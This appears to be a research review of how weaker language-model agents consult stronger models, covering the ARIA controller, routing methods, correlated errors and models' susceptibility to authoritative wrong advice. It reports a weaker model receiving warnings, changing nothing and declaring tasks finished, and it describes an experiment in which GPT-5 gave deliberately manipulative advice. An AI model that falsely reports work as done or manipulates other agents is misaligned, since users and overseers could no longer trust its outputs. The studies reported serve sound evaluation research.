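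For each situation, ARIA keeps two averages: the return after asking and the return after staying silent. If, just before delivery with no error, the average return is 0.62 after asking and 0.41 after staying silent, the trained controller asks. It stays silent when the averages are tied or the situation is new. During training, it chooses at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later, so that both averages have data. Because there are so few averages to estimate, about 150 to 160 training runs per benchmark were enough to produce a policy, and neither language model had to change.

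### What ARIA gained

The weaker model was Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning effort, and the oracle was Gemini 3.1 Pro with high effort. ARIA could make at most four requests per task. The test sets were 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 telephone-company customer service tasks from τ²-bench. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost of one pass through each test set, averaged over three passes:

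| System | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Coordinating model decides | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Advice at the first moment only | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
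| Fixed rule: start, stall and end | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Advice at every moment, up to four times | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3%, $22.61 | 22.0%, $11.10 | 78.3%, $7.02 |
| RouteLLM | 30.0%, $25.03 | 28.0%, $21.66 | 88.3%, $9.61 |
| AutoMix | 52.0%, $59.68 | 22.0%, $16.51 | 97.5%, $24.98 |
| Oracle alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

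On SWE-bench, ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models for less than half the oracle's cost. Sending whole tasks to the oracle at random would have solved about 32% for the same money. ARIA solved 15 more tasks than the weaker model alone, at 71 cents per additional task. Using the oracle for everything would have solved seven more than ARIA, at $3.40 per additional task.

On SWE-bench, ARIA's runs made about 26% more model calls than the weaker model made alone, not counting consultations, so the advice didn't shorten the work. On τ²-bench they made about 7% fewer, and ARIA closed 81% of the gap for about a third of the oracle's cost.

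The result on Terminal-Bench is much weaker. ARIA closed 44% of the gap and scored only about 4 points higher than random mixing at the same cost. Using the fixed rule led to just as many solved tasks but cost $2.54 more, and giving advice at every moment led to slightly more solved tasks but cost $3.01 more. ARIA's lead over random timing was also 4 points, but the results of both varied by about 5 points from one pass to the next.

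One likely reason is that the command-line tasks differ so much that experience with one is of little use on another. The training set was also easier than the test set. Sowietzki and colleagues removed training tasks that neither model had ever solved, but such tasks made up 30% of the test set, so the controller had little chance to learn when advice would not help.

### Timing and the amount of advice

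The comparison with random timing is the best evidence that it matters when a model consults. On SWE-bench, the random policy made 2.53 requests per task and ARIA made 2.78, but ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks. The fixed rule, which follows Anthropic's advice on when to consult, made 2.75 requests per task and solved 6.7 points fewer than ARIA, or about three tasks out of 50. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of good timing without training anything.

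In software repair, the most valuable time to consult seems to be just before delivery, when ARIA made 53.5% of its SWE-bench requests. Sowietzki and colleagues trained the controller three times. Four situations can arise at that point, and across the three versions the controller chose to ask in 11 of the 12 cases. Their choices often differed at earlier points.

The random choices during training also allowed an estimate of the effect of advice in each situation. When the work showed no error and the weaker model hadn't yet received advice, asking before delivery raised the success rate by an estimated 54 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 85. When the model had already received advice, the estimate was 24 points. Both estimates are probably too high for ordinary tasks, because every SWE-bench training task had been solved by at least one of the two models. Asking at this point can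 also lead to an extra round of revision, which no system in the comparison got without advice, so part of the benefit may come from the extra revision.

This helps explain why asking at every moment did poorly on SWE-bench. ARIA's runs had between five and six moments on average when it could ask, so a policy that always asks will often use up its four requests before delivery. With a limit of ten requests, always asking solved 54.7% of the tasks, more than ARIA, for $27.81. The additional tasks cost about $1.71 each, close to the $1.66 implied by ARIA's training price, so the two policies are about equally good at that price.

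The larger limit was less useful elsewhere. It added 4 points on Terminal-Bench for $6.74, and on τ²-bench it lowered success while adding $5.04 to the cost. A customer service run had about 18 moments when ARIA could request a consultation. ARIA made no request at most of them, and 82% of its requests came from the fourth moment onwards but before delivery.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a language model advises a program that is learning simple tasks. On one task, the program did slightly better than it did without advice when a controller made about 80 requests. With about 3,400 requests, it did worse than with none, because the adviser's mistakes overrode the choices of a program that was improving by itself. On a second task, the controller made around 60 requests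 that brought no measurable benefit.

### When the coordinating model chooses

Sowietzki and colleagues also let the coordinating model call the oracle whenever it wanted. On SWE-bench it made only 0.41 requests per task, 77% of them in the last third of the run, and solved 29.3% of the tasks. ARIA often asked late too, so the coordinating model's bigger problem was probably that it asked too rarely. Haiku also asked too rarely on coding tasks before Anthropic added a reminder.

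The few requests were still worth their price, because random mixing at the same cost would have solved about 23% of tasks. On τ²-bench, the coordinating model achieved 72% of ARIA's improvement while making less than a sixth as many requests and costing $1.61 less. The case against self-assessment is therefore strong for software repair but fairly weak for customer service.

### Methods that decide once per task

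FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and AutoMix choose a model for a whole task, either from its description or after a finished attempt. On SWE-bench, none of them beat random mixing. AutoMix solved 52.0% but cost $13.78 more than the oracle alone. The billing records imply that it handed over about 71% of the tasks after paying for the weaker model's attempt and self-check.

On Terminal-Bench, AutoMix passed only about 6% of the tasks to the stronger model, although the weaker model failed on nearly 80%. A self-check can therefore be far too strict on one set of tasks and far too lenient on another. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM beat random mixing on τ²-bench, but by less than ARIA did. AutoMix, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM were all designed for single questions, so these results are weak evidence of how well they work on that kind of task.

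### When the weaker model ignores the advice

Sowietzki and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the failed runs by main cause, using a published list of 14 ways in which systems of several agents fail. These are the results for SWE-bench:

| System | Failures mainly due to poor checking of the work | Failures mainly due to ignored advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at random moments | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed rule | 46% | 47% |
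| ARIA | 34% | 58% |

Some of this shift occurs because removing one cause of failure increases the share of the others. But the number of runs with ignored advice also rose, from roughly 16 out of 150 with random timing to roughly 45 with ARIA. The weaker model ignored advice most often just before delivery, when ARIA is most useful. It ignored 36% to 40% of the advice at that point. On τ²-bench, it ignored less than 7%.

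Human readers checked 40 of the failed runs and agreed with Gemini on 35, but on only seven of the ten from ARIA. Whenever the oracle's last message in these runs was a warning that the work was off track, the weaker model received it, changed nothing and declared the task finished.

Better use of the advice wouldn't make all 45 runs succeed. If it did, ARIA would solve 78% of the tasks, far more than the 62% that the oracle solves alone. In some of these runs, the advice was probably not good enough or the weaker model couldn't have carried it out.

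Other agent systems have the same problem. In *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026), specialist models review the plan of a main model during long tasks. In twelve reviews, the specialists proposed a different next step. The main model partly followed two of these proposals and kept its own plan in the other ten cases. One of the two was to print the raw reply from a database after a failed query, which revealed the error and led to the missing data.

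A developer who can train the adviser can select it by how much its advice helps. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes training a small adviser to imitate a teacher's advice, and choosing among versions by how much each one raises the advised model's score rather than by how closely it matches the teacher.

### How far the results carry over

All of ARIA's results come from one pair of models, one agent system and test sets of 40 or 50 tasks. The weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, also did unusually badly. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports a score of 78% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% in ARIA's tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026) lists 58.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 12 points, compared with ARIA's 30. Low reasoning effort, the agent system and the choice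 of tasks may all contribute. It is worth trying more reasoning or a better agent system before paying for advice.

The evidence on higher prices is indirect. Sowietzki and colleagues didn't train new controllers for them. They recalculated the returns of the old training runs and tested the resulting policies on SWE-bench:

| Price per request | Requests per task | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
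| 0.029 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.103 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.147 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

Success drops steeply as requests become rarer. But in the old runs, an early request was often followed by others that a policy that asks less often wouldn't make, so the value recorded for the early request can be misleading. A controller trained with the higher penalty per request might do better.

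The reported costs also leave out training. At the prices of the test runs, 150 training runs would cost about $66, and running both models on the 100 candidate training tasks would cost about $115. ARIA saves about 26 cents per task compared with a random mix that solves as many tasks, so a company would have to run around 700 similar tasks to recover both costs.

### Reading a few turns before a hand-over

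A separate controller can also use the weaker model's early work to decide whether to hand over the whole task. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does this for software repair. The weaker model works for up to four turns, finding files and running tests. A 7-billion-parameter model then reads the task description and these turns and predicts whether the weaker model will succeed. If the predicted chance is too low, the stronger model starts again from the task description. It doesn't receive the earlier work, because that could lead it into the same mistakes.

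A theorem explains why the early turns can help. Let $U_1$ be the value of leaving the task with the weaker model and $U_2$ the value of handing it over, both after costs. With information $Z$, the best possible policy achieves

$$V(Z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_1\mid Z],\ \mathbb{E}[U_2\mid Z]\}\bigr].$$

If $Q$ is the task description and $S_t$ is the description plus the first $t$ turns, then $V(S_t)\ge V(Q)$. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them. The average sum is the same whatever the policy knows. The expected absolute difference can shrink but cannot grow when the policy is unable to tell different tasks apart, because cases that favour one model cancel cases that favour the other.

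Suppose one description fits two equally common problems, a typing error and a fault that runs through several modules. For the typing error, the value is 0.90 if the weaker model keeps the problem and 0.80 if it hands it over. For the fault, the values are 0.20 and 0.60. If only the description is available, the best choice is to hand over everything, for an average of 0.70. If the early turns reveal which problem it is, the weaker model can keep the typing errors and hand over only the faults, which raises the average to 0.75.

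The theorem assumes that the extra information has no cost and that the estimates are perfect. If the turns cost 0.02 on each task that the policy then hands over, the gain in this example falls from 0.05 to 0.04. A trained predictor can also be wrong, so routing in practice can get worse with more information.

Son and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the stronger model and scored each router by the area under its cost-accuracy curve, where higher is better. They say random mixing scores 0, although the area they describe would be 0.5.

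| Test set and weaker model | Best router that reads only the description | SWE-Router after 1 to 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | 0.565 | 0.694 to 0.709 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.627 | 0.718 to 0.780 |
| SWE-Smith, GPT-5 mini | 0.626 | 0.482 to 0.547 |
| SWE-Smith, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.555 | 0.547 to 0.571 |

The early turns helped considerably on SWE-bench Verified, but the test used only 100 of the benchmark's tasks, and the other 400 were in the training data. On SWE-Smith, where the test tasks came from software projects not seen in training, the early turns made little difference with DeepSeek and made results worse with GPT-5 mini. Son and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the change of projects. A company using such a router should therefore train it on its own code.

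It's also unclear what caused the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, the router predicted the weaker model's success about equally well with or without the turns, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Under Bouchard's formula, routing can still improve if the score becomes less closely related to the stronger model's failures. The improvement may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks.

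*Scrouting* (2026) uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model for the exploration. The system tests this model's claims to have reproduced the fault and removes the false ones. The remaining findings then go to whichever of four strong models the router picks.

A controller can also keep watching instead of deciding after a fixed number of turns. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, add up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions, and hand over for good when

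$$\pi(x)\,F\bigl(R(t)\bigr)\ge\alpha.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the estimated chance that the stronger model would succeed on task $x$, $R(t)$ is the trouble so far, and $F$ is the estimated chance that this much trouble justifies a hand-over. Including $\pi(x)$ stops the policy from spending money on tasks that the stronger model would probably fail. SWE-Router's rule does not take this chance of failure into account. After a hand-over, the stronger model continues from where the weaker one stopped.

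They compared this with a router modelled on SWE-Router, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the stronger one. On 134 simulated household tasks with a 9-billion-parameter weaker model, their method solved 45.5% and cost a fifth less than the other router, which solved 35.8%. Randomly mixing the two models would have solved about 43% at the same cost as the other router, so reading the first few turns gave worse results than mixing at random on these tasks. On 67 data analysis tasks, their method solved 49 and the other router 45. The stronger model alone solved 46 and cost nearly twice as much as their method.

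## When the stronger model is wrong

On Lei and Huang's data analysis tasks, two models working together solved three more tasks than the stronger model alone, which suggests the stronger model failed on some tasks the weaker model could do. A stronger model may make the same mistakes as the weaker one, lead it to abandon right answers, or be worse at a particular kind of task despite a better average.

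### Repairs minus damage

Let $a$ be the share of the weaker model's wrong answers that asking turns into right ones, and $d$ the share of its right answers that asking turns into wrong ones. If the weaker model is right with probability $p$ alone, its accuracy after asking is

$$q=p+(1-p)\,a-p\,d.$$

The second term is the repairs and the third is the damage. Asking raises accuracy only when

$$\frac{a}{d}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

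If the weaker model is right 80% of the time, $a$ has to be more than four times $d$, but if it is right only 30% of the time, $a$ can be less than half of $d$. This is another reason to ask only when confidence is low, because the weaker model then has few right answers for the stronger one to spoil.

Take 100 invented problems, of which the weaker model solves 80 alone and the oracle solves 85:

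| | Oracle's advice is right | Oracle's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model right alone | 70 | 10 |
| Weaker model wrong alone | 15 | 5 |

Suppose the weaker model follows all advice. Wrong advice then spoils ten of its right answers. Right advice could repair 15 wrong ones, but the weaker model carries it out successfully only six times. It therefore solves $80+6-10=76$, so consulting a more accurate model has lowered its accuracy by 4 points. If it had handed over to the stronger model, that model would have solved 85. If the weaker model had rejected half of the advice that spoiled its answers, it would have solved 81.

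### Mistakes that both models make

The oracle can't fix the five problems that neither model can solve, and it may even confirm the weaker model's wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

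More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often, so consulting a stronger model from another company probably removes only a small part of the overlap.

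At a rate of 60%, the two models would give the same wrong answer to three of the five problems they both get wrong. They would agree on 73 problems and be right on 70 of them, so agreement is still good evidence of a correct answer when the problems are easy. On a harder set, where both are right on 20 problems and both wrong on 40, they would agree on 44 and be right on fewer than half of those.

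A model also accepts a wrong answer most readily when it tends to make the same mistake itself. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) identified each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. They then showed the model either that answer or another wrong number about equally far from the truth, as if it came from a user or a tool. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other numbers 6% of the time.

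### Right answers spoiled by wrong advice

Models often give up right answers when a source that sounds reliable contradicts them. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a certain wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no more likely to answer wrongly with the note than without it.

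In a consultation, the weaker model has usually done some work before it asks. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested how this affects Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. The advice was either a bare answer or an answer with reasons, and the model either could or couldn't see its own earlier solution:

| Own solution in view | Advice | Right answers that ended wrong after wrong advice | Wrong answers that ended right after correct advice |
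|---|---|---|---|
| No | Bare answer | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| No | Answer with reasons | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Yes | Bare answer | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Yes | Answer with reasons | 20.5% | 71.4% |

The model was less likely to change its answer when it was shown its own solution, whether that solution was right or wrong. It was more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, even when the reasons were false.

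The best arrangement therefore depends on how often the oracle is right. Suppose the weaker model is right on half of such questions. If the advice is right 80% of the time, giving reasons and hiding the earlier solution raises accuracy by about 34 points, while giving a bare answer and showing the solution raises it by only 9. If the advice is right 20% of the time, the first arrangement lowers accuracy by about 7 points and the second raises it by about 2. These figures are rough because some answers would have changed without any advice.

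The wording of the advice also matters. On questions that the model almost always answered correctly on its own, Ni found that attributing a false argument to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 25 points. Stating the answer firmly instead of tentatively raised it by 27 points. Introducing the oracle as an expert may therefore make its mistakes more harmful.

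Expert labels don't make a model better at telling good advice from bad. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six simulated colleagues. As the number of colleagues with a senior job title rose from one to five, the models switched to those colleagues' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

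When all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the colleagues disagreed. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when they disagreed. The damage thus increased more than the repairs, partly because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder and the colleagues gave no reasons. These figures are averages over models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5 almost always followed the group, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma 2 seldom changed its answer.

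In these experiments, the researchers planted the wrong answers. The results show how readily models accept bad advice, but not how often a real oracle gives it. Kawada and Kellis connect the two with a formula for how reliable a source must be. If the weaker model's accuracy is $P_+$ after correct advice and $P_-$ after wrong advice, and $P_+$ is the larger, asking helps when the advice is right more often than

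$$\frac{p-P_-}{P_+-P_-}.$$

Showing a model a wrong number close to the truth cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% on questions it usually answered correctly alone. If correct advice raised accuracy to 95%, the source would have to be right at least 74% of the time for consulting it not to lower accuracy overall. On questions that a model almost never solved alone, the same kind of wrong number raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, so even a source that was always wrong in this way would have helped.

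Asking a fairly reliable source was still a good default. With a source that was right 80% of the time, always asking lowered nine models' accuracy by at most 9.5 points compared with asking only when it helped, while never asking lowered it by 18 to 35 points. These figures cover arithmetic problems that each model solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

### Better on average but worse at the task

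A general model can be weaker than a specialised system in that system's own field. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* gives results for 220 finance questions. A specialised system scored 52.9% at 93 cents per question. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 46.8% at $3.03, so handing it these questions would have lowered the score and more than tripled the cost. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than the specialised system, at 55.9%, but cost $6.89 per question. The two general models ran in different software from the specialised system, which may explain part of the gap.

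*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which the agent that asks is a small neural network rather than a language model. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning to cross a frozen lake, represented as a square grid with holes in it. It moves one square at a time and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The advisers are Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

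To decide when to ask, the system runs the network 100 times on the same position, each time with a random 20% of its units switched off. Each run $i$ gives a probability $p_i(a)$ for every move $a$, and $\bar p(a)$ is the average over the runs. The system adds two measures of uncertainty, one for how much the runs differ and one for how undecided each run is:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_a p_i(a)\log p_i(a)\;=\;-\sum_a \bar p(a)\log\bar p(a).$$

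The terms in $\log p_i(a)$ cancel, so the sum depends only on the average probabilities. The system therefore can't distinguish an unfamiliar position from one with two equally good moves, where advice is useless. If the sum reaches a threshold, a language model receives a description of the nearby squares and the agent's intended move, and its reply replaces that move.

On new maps of the same size as those in training, the advisers didn't help. With an 8×8 grid, the agent alone reached the goal on 79 of 100 attempts. Most advisers left this unchanged because they almost always repeated the agent's intended move. The 3-billion-parameter model changed 6.6% of the moves it was asked about, and the agent then succeeded 71 times. The agent succeeded 77 times with the 14-billion-parameter model and took longer routes with the 7-billion-parameter model. Language models that chose every move on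 their own scored close to zero on these test maps, so the agent was much better than the models advising it.

The results were very different when an agent trained on 8×8 grids had to cross smaller ones:

| Adviser | Average reward, 4×4 grid | Average reward, 7×7 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
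| 14 billion | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 32 billion | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 72 billion | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The agent was so uncertain on these grids that it asked at every step. The rise from 0.00 to 0.95 shows that a large enough adviser could take over when the agent didn't know what to do, but not whether the threshold triggers requests at the right moments. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the combination works where both parts fail alone. However, they tested the language models alone only on grids of 6×6 or larger, so their results don't show that the 32-billion-parameter model would have failed on the 4×4 grid without the agent.

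The agent's uncertainty was high with every adviser, but only two of the seven were reliably worth asking.

### Checking the advice

The simplest remedy is to warn the weaker model. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six recent models that had to find a safe download, choose a genuine bargain or pick the right repair for a program. GPT-5, which had the right answers, gave them either helpful or deliberately harmful advice. Helpful advice raised the success rate by 19.9 points on average, and harmful advice lowered it by 40.6. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative raised the success rate by 18.1 points when the advice was harmful, but lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was helpful.

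Asking a model to think again has a similar drawback. In the experiment with simulated colleagues, an extra step of reflection reduced damage from 63.9% to 41.2% when the colleagues were unanimously wrong, but it also reduced repairs from 52.7% to 33.4% when they were unanimously right. Qu et al. found that reflection mostly made the models return to their first answer.

Robinson and colleagues had more success with separate checks. One request extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates this action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A program keeps a level of trust $\lambda$ in the adviser, which starts at 0.5. After the first rating $v$, it becomes

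$$\lambda=0.5+0.5\,|v|\left(\frac{1+v}{2}-0.5\right).$$

If the two actions differ, the program follows the advice only when $\lambda$ is higher than the weaker model's estimated success rate alone.

This recovered 36.4 points when the advice was harmful and lost 17.2 when it was helpful. The formula explains much of the loss. An excellent rating of 0.8 raises trust only to 0.66, but the models succeeded about 70% of the time alone, so the program would usually reject even advice rated that highly. On these averages, the checks help overall only if more than 32% of the advice is harmful, and the simple warning helps only if more than 46% is. Most developers who pay for a stronger model would expect it to be wrong less often than that, so they would need a version that accepts advice more readily.

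The program's control over the final choice matters because a model may adopt an answer that it would reject if asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values had to satisfy a list of conditions. When a proposed solution broke a condition, the models still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters rejected every such solution when asked to check it separately, but adopted all of them when asked to solve the puzzle. Writing out more reasoning may help models reject wrong answers. On science problems, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters accepted 45% of wrong answers when it wrote the least reasoning and 21% when it wrote the most.

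In the example with 100 problems, suppose a check lets through 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. Repairs fall from 6 to 5.4 and damage from 10 to 3, so the weaker model solves 82.4 problems instead of 76. The weaker model's own check may do less well, because it is likely to miss mistakes it would also make. Running a test or opening the relevant file gives more independent evidence. Anthropic's advisor can't do either, so the weaker model has to.

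Some instructions for advisor tools tell the weaker model to depart from the advice if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts it. They also warn that if the weaker model's work passes its own test, this doesn't refute the advice, since the test may not cover the problem the stronger model found. If the advice conflicts with earlier evidence, the weaker model should describe the conflict to the stronger model and ask once more.

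Asking the oracle again makes sense when the weaker model can point to evidence the first answer missed, though support for this is indirect. The oracle may also change its answer too readily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that opposing advice changed language models' confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. The weaker model should therefore quote the evidence, such as a failed test, rather than only say that it disagrees.

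More scepticism can also make a model ignore good advice, as the weaker model in the ARIA experiments often did just before delivery. Counting the repaired and spoiled answers on marked tasks shows which problem is larger. The standard error of the difference between the two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. With 6 repaired and 10 spoiled out of 100 tasks, the difference is −4 and its standard error is 4, so the loss could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks and the same rates, the difference would be −16 with a standard error of 8, which is fairly good evidence that asking does harm.
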